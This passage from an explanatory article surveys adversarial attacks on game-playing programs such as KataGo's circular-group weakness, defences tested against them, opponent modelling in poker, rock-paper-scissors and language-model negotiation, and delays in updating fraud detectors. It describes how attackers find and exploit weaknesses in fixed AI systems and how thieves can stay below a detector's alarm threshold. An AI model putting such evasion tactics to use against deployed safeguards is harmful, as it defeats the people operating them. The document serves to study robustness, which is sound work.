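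The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a loop, then surrounds the group and captures it. In one game described in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker played mostly near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. At move 74 it began to use stones that had looked dead, and over more than 100 moves it completed the trap. For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

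In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes the weakness to the network's reliance on shortcuts that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule fails for a group that forms a loop. Loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network evaluates them as if they were ordinary groups. As with the *Pong* agents that tracked their opponent's paddle, ordinary practice rarely exposed the mistake. In self-play, both sides also have the same weakness, so neither plays to exploit it.

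### A tactic that people could learn

The attacking program did not transfer well to other Go programs. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. It still chose its moves as if its opponents would reply like KataGo. Even these win rates are high compared with those of an ordinary player who loses to amateurs, who would almost never beat either program.

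People transferred the idea much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then used the tactic without a computer's help. On a public server, the expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the tactic against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

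Discovering the weakness took thousands of processor-days, but a skilled person could learn to exploit it from game records. The difficulty of finding a weakness therefore protects a system only until someone finds it. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a tactic against an open system and use it against a closed one.

### Three defences tested in 2024

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the circular attack was under way. In May 2023, a version using only 32 visits beat the old attacker in all 50 games. But after another 1,155 processor-days of training against repaired versions, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different loop.

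Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. For each one, they measured how well the program resisted earlier attackers, then trained new attackers against it. The results apply to the networks of 2023 and 2024:

| Defence | Earlier attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
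| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096; another attacker 42% at 65,536 |
| A transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The first row covers KataGo's December 2023 network, which had more than twice as much training on circular positions as the May version. The original attacker never beat it. Further training raised that attacker's win rate to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. The 27 per cent figure, from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board*, shows the benefit of extra search.

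Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to loops. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and then a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from making the capture it needed in return. This *gift attack* won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits. The attacker was trained with 6 per cent as much compute as KataGo. The team estimates that the KataGo network it beat becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

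In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The team trained another attacker, which made bigger, oblong loops and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It soon learned to beat that attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits, but each new attacker usually found another way to win. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits had never played against the intermediate versions, and training it took less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the final program.

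With the third defence, the team tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional layers process the board locally, so the network might have learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large loops. The team therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but it was still vulnerable. Even the original attacker, which hadn't trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of their games, so convolution can't be the only cause.

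Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences didn't generalise. Almost all the effective attackers used loops, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who understands one of these attacks can easily deal with the others, but KataGo learned to handle only particular kinds of loop. The team also suspects that self-play provides too little variety, because the program only plays against an opponent that chooses moves the way it does.

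Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A defender who sees each new attack can therefore fix the weakness with relatively little compute. But a fixed system can't respond to new attacks, so its developers have to find them before they release it.

### Repairs overnight and practice in advance

The poker program Libratus could change its strategy in response to its opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals over 20 days. Players may bet any amount in no-limit poker, but Libratus had calculated its strategy in advance for only some bet sizes and treated other bets as if they were similar to those. The professionals tried unusual bets to find the gaps this left. Brown and Sandholm (2018), who built the program, explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit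 poker* that it used the professionals' own bets to decide which gaps to fill. Overnight, it calculated responses to bets that they had used often and that differed most from those it already covered.

Libratus won the 120,000-hand match by about $1.76 million in chips, an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet, here $100). The match doesn't show how much the repairs contributed, because Libratus also recalculated its strategy during the later stages of each hand, and no version without the repairs played the professionals.

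Libratus calculated responses that would be hard for any opponent to exploit, rather than ones that took advantage of the professionals' habits. Repairing one weakness was therefore unlikely to create another. The underlying method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, repeatedly adjusts a strategy to favour actions that would have done better, and in two-player poker this brings the strategy's exploitability towards zero. Wang and colleagues note that the method is difficult to apply to games with far more possible situations.

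DeepMind's AlphaStar trained against agents that looked for its weaknesses. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a *league* of agents with different roles. The main agents trained against themselves and past versions, and played more often against the opponents they found hardest to beat. Other agents, called main exploiters, trained only to beat the current main agents, even if this left the exploiters vulnerable to other opponents. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Some exploiters periodically returned to a starting point based on human games, which encouraged them to find new tactics instead of refining old ones.

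AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions of them as opponents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players, but it played those ranked games anonymously, so its opponents couldn't study it or practise against it. The ranking shows that AlphaStar was strong against unprepared opponents, but gives little evidence of how exploitable it was.

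The public had more opportunity to study OpenAI Five. It played a restricted version of Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and trained mostly against its current self, with some games against past versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then spent four days playing anyone who wanted a game. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. A few teams had found ways of winning that they could repeat. Only 29 teams accounted for its 42 losses, so 13 of those losses were to teams that had already beaten it.

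A win rate of 99.4 per cent is an average over thousands of teams, most of which had no special tactic. Exploitability depends on how well the best opponent does, and a team with a reliable method might win half its games without noticeably changing the average. The teams also had only four days to look for such a method, whereas the KataGo attackers could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as they wanted.

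The outcomes differed because of which side could learn, and when. KataGo's attackers and the Dota players learned between games, while the systems they faced stayed the same. Libratus changed each night, so a weakness the professionals found one day might be gone the next. AlphaStar could learn from its exploiters' attacks in advance, but it couldn't adapt to new ones once it was playing in public.

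A Go match in July 2026 shows how a person can adapt between games against a strong program. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he lost the first game, in which an unfamiliar move troubled him, but replied differently when KataGo made the same opening move in the second. He chose a long, well-known sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room to create complications.

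Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Three games are too few to show that his changes led to these wins, especially since the head start gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning before the first move. He said he wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms.

### Whether more search or training would help

More search makes a program stronger and can reveal that a position is dangerous even if the network evaluates it wrongly, but it does not always remove such weaknesses. At 10 million visits, KataGo needed more than an hour per move on a good home computer and still lost 72 per cent of its games. The network's evaluations also guide the search, so if the network rates a group as almost certainly safe, the program may spend little time examining moves that threaten it.

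The combination of search and training is more promising. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, raising the search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut one new attacker's win rate from 81 to 4 per cent, but another attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Other researchers found a similar weakness outside KataGo, in a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Their attacker won 90 per cent of games when the replica didn't search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

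If a system trains on more attacks, finding new ones might eventually take too much compute. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate after KataGo had trained on circular positions. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it may have so many errors that an attacker can always find another. The gift attack is evidence for the second possibility, but the increase in compute needed to attack suggests that easy attacks are limited in number.

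Wu's more recent assessment, which Go Magic published in March 2026, lies between the two. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The size of the loop, the number of empty points around each group and the presence of a third or fourth group can all matter, and they combine in too many ways for the training data to cover. He says people can often grasp the key idea from a few examples.

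Making a system's remaining errors rarer helps most against opponents who run into them by chance. Suppose a program misjudges a position that arises in one ordinary game in a million. Correcting the error would make no measurable difference to the program's average strength, but an attacker who can reach that position in every game could win every time.

A better network might generalise from fewer examples. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with alternating residual and transformer blocks handles circular patterns in Go better than earlier designs. Tseng and colleagues cite a similar hybrid that was more robust than a convolutional network but still made mistakes on known circular positions. Success on known positions is weak evidence about new attacks, since KataGo beat the original attacker and then lost to that attacker's successors.

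KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. According to its training log, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, according to the log, but it contains no results against newly trained attackers. The 2024 win rates therefore aren't reliable estimates for the current program, which may be harder to exploit or may just have different weaknesses.

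Faster ways of finding attacks would help developers prepare, because the search for attacks was the resource-intensive part of the nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. But attackers could use such a method too.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defending program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This would remove the fixed target that made the KataGo attacks possible. The program would also have to detect a new tactic from the first few games in which it appears, and KataGo often didn't detect the circular attack until one move before it lost the group.

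## Modelling an opponent and answering it

A program that plays every game with the same policy, as KataGo did, is safe only if it has no weakness that an opponent can find. The alternative is *opponent modelling*, in which a player infers the opponent's strategy from their moves and chooses the best response. This can win more than equilibrium play, which no opponent can exploit, but a player who leaves equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habit becomes exploitable too.

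Most of the strongest game programs avoid that risk. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a form of chess with hidden pieces, which plays close to equilibrium whoever it faces. Libratus analysed its opponents' bets, but only to repair gaps in its own strategy.

### How long a habit takes to recognise

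Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays like the program in the exploitability example, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is now worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper gains 0.25 points a round on average, while playing at random averages zero.

The player first has to recognise the habit. Suppose it initially considers this opponent and a random one equally likely. The first plays rock with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/3, so each rock multiplies the odds in favour of the habit by 1.5. Any other move multiplies them by 0.75. Half the moves are rock, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

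$$0.5\ln 1.5 + 0.5\ln 0.75 = 0.0589$$

a round. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 51 rounds. Luck matters a great deal, and in about 13 per cent of matches the evidence after 51 rounds still favours the random opponent.

If the habit lasts 500 rounds, a player who waits 51 rounds before responding can still collect about 112 of the 125 available points. If the opponent changes tactics every 50 rounds, that player responds too late. An opponent who notices the response can also switch to scissors and win every round, and each loss cancels the player's gain from four earlier rounds.

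Waiting makes sense only because of such dangers. If the player knew the opponent was one of the original two, it could play paper from the first round, since paper does as well as any other move against random play.

Stronger habits are easier to spot. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people in 300-round matches against 15 simple bots. Some of the bots followed a pattern 90 per cent of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten their own last one. If the other two moves share the remaining 10 per cent, a player who knows which pattern to look for needs four or five rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the bot is following it.

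The best models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, won more often than people and could beat more complex bots. Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that would predict each player's choices. The program that best described Gemini kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the one that best described people. Such a program may predict choices without matching how a player makes them. All the researchers worked at Google, which develops Gemini. Every bot kept to one rule throughout, so the matches don't show how well people or models cope when an opponent changes its rule.

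### Beliefs about types of opponent

A player can consider more than two types of opponent. In *Bayesian opponent modelling*, it assigns each type a probability and updates these probabilities after every move by Bayes' rule, as EMPA did with its candidate descriptions of a game. It then weights each type's predicted moves by that type's probability and chooses the best response to the combined prediction.

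Too much certainty makes this method slow to notice a change. Suppose the learner considers two types of opponent, one favouring rock and the other scissors. Each plays its favourite half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Every rock doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type, and every scissors halves them. After 200 rounds against the type that favours rock, the odds have doubled about 50 times on balance. If the opponent then starts to favour scissors, the learner needs about another 200 rounds to return to even odds. If its belief in either type can't fall below 1 per cent, it needs fewer than 30 rounds.

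The method in *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) uses such a minimum and also learns the types themselves. It updates its beliefs about the current opponent after every observed move, but changes its descriptions of the types slowly, using data from many opponents. In twelve small artificial games, it had lower total regret after opponents switched behaviour than the other methods tested that learn only during play. The paper does not compare it with systems trained in advance on a population of opponents.

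They also prove that a model which predicts an opponent better can leave a player less prepared for a change, because the player's own actions determine what it sees. For example, two poker opponents may both fold to small bets, while only one folds to large bets. A player who never bets large can predict both perfectly without learning which is which, and will not know what to do when the bets get larger.

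### Networks that adapt to an opponent

A network can learn to adapt without an explicit list of opponent types. In an early demonstration, *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated wrestlers with four, six or eight legs. Each wrestler met the same opponent over several rounds and could update its network's weights between rounds. The training extended MAML, which searches for starting weights that are easy to adjust. It scored each updated policy in the next environment instead of the one that supplied the data, which rewarded updates that would still work after a change.

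Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained more than a hundred agents, some with fixed policies, and found that those that could adapt were much better competitors. An adaptive wrestler could quickly learn to beat a stronger one that did not adapt. They add that the method works only if a new environment is similar enough to earlier ones, so it might have failed against a wholly new style of wrestling.

A newer system uses the history of play to respond to its opponent without changing its weights. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to play Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The network receives this history along with running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. In the first phase of training, it played at equilibrium and learned to predict the opponent's actions. In the second,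 it learned to respond to them, and training pulled it back towards equilibrium more strongly when the opponent had few weaknesses.

It trained against 50 artificial opponents and then faced 12 new ones of the same general kinds. This table compares its gain over equilibrium play with the most that a perfect answer could gain, in big blinds per hand:

| Opponent | Perfect answer | StratFormer |
|---|---|---|
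| Raises far too often | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Plays too many hands and raises often | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Calls far too often | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Folds somewhat too often | 0.34 | −0.021 |
| Calls somewhat too often | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Plays at equilibrium | 0 | −0.050 |

StratFormer gained against 8 of the 12 opponents and averaged +0.106, less than a quarter of the available gain. Without the opponent in the first row, the average would be +0.041. Caen and colleagues suggest that StratFormer bluffed too much against players who rarely fold. Besides predicting that an opponent will call, the network must therefore learn that bluffing such an opponent is pointless. None of the opponents changed strategy during a match, and the researchers leave that test to future work.

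### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

Language models can recognise patterns in rock-paper-scissors, but they do less well in repeated negotiations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggle over an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth up to 63 to the buyer, so a deal at 50 would earn the seller 7 and the buyer 13. The models negotiated 20 times with the same partner, and the researchers asked them to learn from the earlier rounds, which they could see in full. The researchers also tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as acting desperate or insisting on fairness. With most combinations, the models earned about as much in the last five rounds as in the first five.

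The remedy adapts *fictitious play*, a method from the 1950s in which a player counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Counting doesn't work for negotiations because the same sentence rarely occurs twice, so a second language model reads the history, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. Before each message, the negotiating model generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. It plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent once for each draft, then sends the draft that led to the highest reward.

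With this method, rewards rose over repeated episodes, and the simulated opponent became more accurate as the history grew. The researchers also tested three other model families against Gemini and measured the change in reward compared with the plain model:

| Method | Claude, buyer | Claude, seller | Qwen, buyer | Qwen, seller | Llama, buyer | Llama, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +11.2 | – | – |
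| Rating the drafts without simulation | +0.7 | +2.1 | +4.1 | +18.1 | −1.8 | +10.6 |
| Imagining both sides in one answer | +0.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +11.1 | +0.3 | +5.3 |
| Separate simulated opponent | +3.0 | +2.8 | +10.0 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +14.7 |

The separate simulation was best in all six columns, though some margins are well within the reported uncertainty. The paper doesn't say whether these rewards were rescaled, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gains. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may benefit less from a separate simulation.

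When simulating with four drafts, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as the plain model and gained 12.1. With ten drafts, it used 29 times as many and gained 12.7.

Errors in a simulated opponent can add up over a negotiation. Liu and colleagues prove that when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the simulated opponent's predicted probabilities are off by at most ε_h at turn h, the estimated value of any plan is off by at most the sum of these errors. Five turns with an error of 0.02 each could shift the estimate by up to 0.1.

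The plan that looks best can fall short of the truly best one by twice that amount, because the errors can overstate the value of the first and understate the value of the second. The paper's own bound omits this factor of two, but a coin toss shows that it is needed. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.50 and the true probability is 0.55, the error is 0.05. The model rates heads and tails equally, so a player relying on it may pick tails and win 45 per cent of the time instead of 55.

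### Limiting what the player can lose

*Safe exploitation* limits the damage from a wrong model. Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) defines it as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing, on average, at least what equilibrium play would earn. Other versions allow a small, fixed loss.

One way to find such a strategy is the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model ĝ with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. If u is the player's average score, it chooses the strategy x that achieves

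$$\max_x \left[\,p\,u(x,\hat g) + (1-p)\min_g u(x,g)\right]$$

For the opponent who plays rock half the time, there are three solutions:

| Trust in the model, p | Player's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | All three moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the full gain with a third of the risk. It never plays scissors, the move that does worst against this opponent, but plays rock often enough to limit the loss if the opponent switches to scissors. A cruder compromise, playing paper a third of the time and at random otherwise, has the same worst loss but gains only 0.083. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that the restricted response does best against the model among all strategies that keep the possible loss below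 some limit.

The trade-off can be even better in poker. Li and Huang (2026) found in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* that a restricted response with p = 0.5 earned 46 per cent of the largest possible gain against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, at 6 per cent of the exploitability.

Their own method acts on a habit only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. It assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data, computes a restricted response, and calculates the most that any opponent could win against that response. It uses the response only if this amount is within a limit set in advance. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the gain but can't push the expected loss over the limit.

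In tests on three small games, no strategy exceeded its budget in 36,000 hands. In Leduc poker, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that exploited an opponent either fully or not at all. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and the best response, using the same estimates, exceeded the budget 13.6 times over.

This caution takes time. The opponent who plays rock half the time deviates from equilibrium by 16.7 percentage points, so the interval must shrink to about 6.7 points either side. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for a single frequency would need about 216 rounds. Li and Huang use wider intervals, which need more rounds but remain valid however often the program checks them. Calculating the worst loss also means covering the entire game, which is impossible for a game as large as Go.

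*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) tests a similar idea against opponents who change strategy. Its method won 65 per cent as much from weak opponents as an unrestricted best response, and lost 7 per cent as much against the worst-case opponent. It took 8.9 hands to recover after a change, but that figure is not a general estimate of how quickly a poker program can adapt, because the tests used a chosen set of opponents and changes.

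### Testing a tactic on an opponent who learns

A player may need to try a tactic to find out whether it works, but each trial also gives the opponent a chance to learn. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) illustrates this with a pile of eight stones. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the player also takes two, four remain, and the opponent should take one but may wrongly take two. The player's tactic wins only if the opponent makes that mistake, and the opponent makes it less often with practice.

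Suppose the opponent makes the mistake 80 per cent of the time at first, and each game multiplies that probability by 0.99. The player wins about 70 per cent of the first 29 games on average, but its chance of winning the next is just under 60 per cent, because the opponent has learned to make the mistake less often.

A player who wants at least a 60 per cent chance in the next game therefore can't rely on the record alone. Lyu and Xu show that a predictable stopping rule fails even if it requires a lot of evidence. If the player always stops testing after, say, 20 wins, an opponent who keeps count will wait for the twentieth win and then fix the mistake.

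The solution is to keep the stopping point secret. The player privately draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, then keeps a running total that rises as evidence accumulates that the tactic beats the target. The total rises by at most ε per game, where ε is the tolerated chance of choosing a tactic that no longer works. When the total passes the threshold, the player stops and adopts the tactic. An opponent who picks one moment to fix the mistake is therefore unlikely to pick the right one.

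Secrecy doesn't make testing cheap. If the target is q and the tactic starts Δ above it, the number of games needed is proportional to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}$$

compared with q(1 − q)ln(1/ε)/Δ² when the opponent is known never to change. For a target of 60 per cent, a margin of 5 points and a 5 per cent risk of error, the formulas give 1,920 and 288, ignoring constants. The constants could be large, since the proven limits on the first number are 120 and about 102,000. The tactic's advantage must also last for a comparable number of games. If the opponent learns faster than that, no method can meet both requirements, however many games the player is willing to play.

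In simulations where the opponent improved after a set number of losses, the method chose a tactic that still worked in 97.1 per cent of runs, compared with 53.3 per cent for a standard statistical test. It did much worse against a faster learner, a rock-paper-scissors bot that learns the player's habits. Lyu and Xu took 21 recorded matches between people and the bot, and had their method take over from round 101. With a target of 55 per cent and up to 80 more rounds, it found a tactic that still worked in 8.8 per cent of replays. With up to 200 rounds, it succeeded in only 1.6 per cent, because its first test lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn.

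### When the model is wrong

A learner that matches its opponent to a list of types can become very confident in the wrong one. Suppose the list contains only a player who favours rock and a player who favours scissors, but the real opponent favours paper. The opponent then plays rock and scissors equally often, and the learner's odds between the two types drift at random. After 200 rounds, the odds favour one of them by more than 100 to 1 in about half of all matches. If that type is the scissors player, the learner plays rock and loses an average of 0.25 points a round. Adding a random player to the list helps, because its predictions fit the real opponent better than those of the other two types, and the learner can then fall back on equilibrium play.

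An unfamiliar opponent is less of a problem if its aims are familiar. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to compete for food on a small grid where they could see only nearby squares. One agent had a network that predicted where its opponent was heading. Against a new kind of food-seeker, it kept an advantage of 0.31 to 0.52 goals over an agent without the network. In well-trained agents, the advantage vanished against an adversary that could see the whole grid and followed the learner, because it had no destination of its own to predict.

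Opponents that switch tactics rapidly defeat methods that average over the past. If an opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and then only scissors, basic fictitious play keeps playing paper for about 50 more rounds and loses them all. Forgetting faster would shorten the delay, but the method would then have less data and change its answers more often, and both have the drawbacks described earlier.

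An opponent can also fake a habit. Suppose a learner plays at random until the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the rock habit, and plays paper while they stay there. A deceiver who knows this can play rock eight times in a row, which raises the odds to 25.6 to 1. These rounds break even on average because the learner is still playing at random. The deceiver then plays scissors whenever the learner is playing paper, and rock whenever the odds have dropped below 20. Each rock raises the odds by as much as about 1.4 scissors lower them, so the deceiver can play about 1.4 winning scissors for each rock, and gains about 0.58 points a round for as long as the match lasts.

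The learner is vulnerable because it compares the rock habit only with random play, and not with a preference for scissors or an opponent that reacts to its answers. Even with this flaw, it could cut the loss to about 0.2 points a round by playing the safer mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper.

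## How quickly deployed detectors and safeguards are updated

Most deployed fraud filters are fixed, so they can't adapt during use the way a poker program that models its opponent can change its play mid-match. When fraudsters find a way past a filter, its operators have to notice the change, collect and label examples, retrain the filter, test the new version and release it. The old version keeps making decisions until they finish. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that theoretical work on when to update typically ignores this delay.

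### Noticing the change

Suppose 1 per cent of fraud attempts normally get past a filter, and a new tactic raises this to 10 per cent. The *cumulative-sum test* detects such a change by keeping a running total of the evidence for it. After each attempt, with outcome x_t, the total becomes

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_t)}\right)$$

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of that outcome at the old and new success rates. A successful fraud is ten times as likely at the new rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303. A blocked attempt is slightly less likely at the new rate (0.90 instead of 0.99), so it subtracts 0.095. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of blocked attempts can't delay a later alarm.

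The shop investigates when the total reaches ln 10,000, or 9.21. With this threshold, false alarms come no more than once per 10,000 attempts on average. After the change, the total rises by an average of

$$0.1 \times 2.303 - 0.9 \times 0.095 = 0.144$$

per attempt, so it takes about 64 attempts to reach the threshold. By then, six or seven frauds have succeeded. The threshold is cautious, and in practice false alarms are much rarer than the guarantee. A lower threshold that really did give one false alarm per 10,000 attempts would detect the change after about 40.

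Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the success rate rises only to 2 per cent, a test designed for that change needs about 2,350 attempts. The test designed for a jump to 10 per cent might miss this smaller change altogether, because its total tends to rise only when more than about 4 per cent of attempts succeed. Thieves who know this can keep the rate down by adding attempts that are bound to fail.

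The time this takes depends on how often thieves attack. At 200 attempts a day, 64 attempts take about eight hours, but at two a day they take a month. These times assume that the shop learns the outcome of each attempt immediately.

### How long the system is exposed

In an invented example, a shop takes five days to update its filter after thieves change tactics: one day to notice the new tactic, two to collect and label examples, half a day to retrain the filter, one day to test it and half a day to release it. If thieves change tactics every 30 days, the filter is out of date for 5/30, or 17 per cent, of the time. If they change every five days, it is always out of date, because they switch tactics again just as the shop releases each new version.

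| Time needed for an update | New tactic every 30 days | Every 10 days | Every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 day | 3% | 10% | 20% |

Retraining ten times as fast would lower the 17 per cent only to 15, because retraining takes only half a day out of the five. Halving the time it takes to get labels would lower it to 13 per cent.

The table's figures apply when tactics change at regular intervals. If tactics change at random, once every five days on average, some last long enough for the update to be useful, and the filter is out of date 63 per cent of the time (1 − e^(−5/5)).

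Thieves may instead keep using a tactic until the shop blocks it. If an update takes U days and the thieves then need D days to find another tactic, they have one that gets past the filter for a fraction U/(U + D) of the time. If U and D are both five days, this fraction is half. Halving the update time reduces it only to a third, because the thieves also start looking for a new tactic sooner. The shop could also reduce it to a third by making new tactics take ten days to find.

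The share of time is only a rough guide to losses, because thieves who have found a weakness may make many more attempts while it lasts.

### Waiting for labels

For fraud filters, the longest delay is often the wait for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts this wait at 30 to 180 days from the decision, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, which have to mature first. Several standard drift detectors monitor a model's errors, so they don't work as designed when labels arrive this late.

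Other estimates for card fraud are shorter. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which most labels were available after several days, but adds that payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when evaluating a fraud model. Tax and colleagues gave a range from minutes to weeks. The estimates probably refer to different labels, since an investigator may confirm a fraud the same day, but a customer may take months to dispute a payment.

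Even a short attack can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. With 200 attempts a day and labels that arrive after 30 days, the cumulative-sum test would raise an alarm after 30 days and eight hours. Retraining the filter every night wouldn't help, because the newest labelled payments would always be a month old. Retraining could even do harm if the shop treated every payment without a complaint as honest, because that would train the filter to accept the newest frauds.

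*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that most methods for learning from changing data assume that labels arrive with the data. One exception, *continuous re-evaluation*, allows for delayed labels. While a case is unlabelled, the model trains on labels that arrive for other cases and then makes a new prediction for that case. A shop could use the new prediction to reconsider an order it has approved, but only if the goods haven't shipped.

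Getting labels sooner doesn't always improve results. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tests a system that can retrain a model, alert a person or return to an earlier version. Cutting the label delay to a quarter of its usual length, or to zero, improved the system's overall score on a pooled set of data streams. But in a larger set of runs on one of those streams, INSECTS, removing the delay made the score much worse. Prompt labels may also make the system react sooner to chance fluctuations, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

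### Looking for changes without labels

A shop that can't wait for labels can monitor the payments themselves. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at American Express adapted statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine starts producing unusual parts. The team found that, when computing power was limited, this method detected real changes better than earlier methods.

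This approach works only if the new tactic changes what the payments look like. Suppose 1 per cent of payments are gift cards bought from new accounts, and the fraudulent share of these rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If thieves replace some of the honest buyers, the mix of payments stays the same and the monitor has no change to detect. *Label-Free Detection* cites a benchmark study that confirmed this limit for detectors that use no labels.

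Another option is to estimate the filter's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns. If the filter gives each of 1,000 payments a 1 per cent chance of fraud, the shop should expect ten frauds. But if a new tactic raises the true number to 100, the estimate is still ten. The shop most needs these estimates under drift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that they typically become too optimistic then.

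Investigators can write rules by hand, and some payments can be approved regardless of the filter's output. Both measures can partly help, but neither removes the delay for frauds that only the cardholder can recognise.

### How accuracy falls with time

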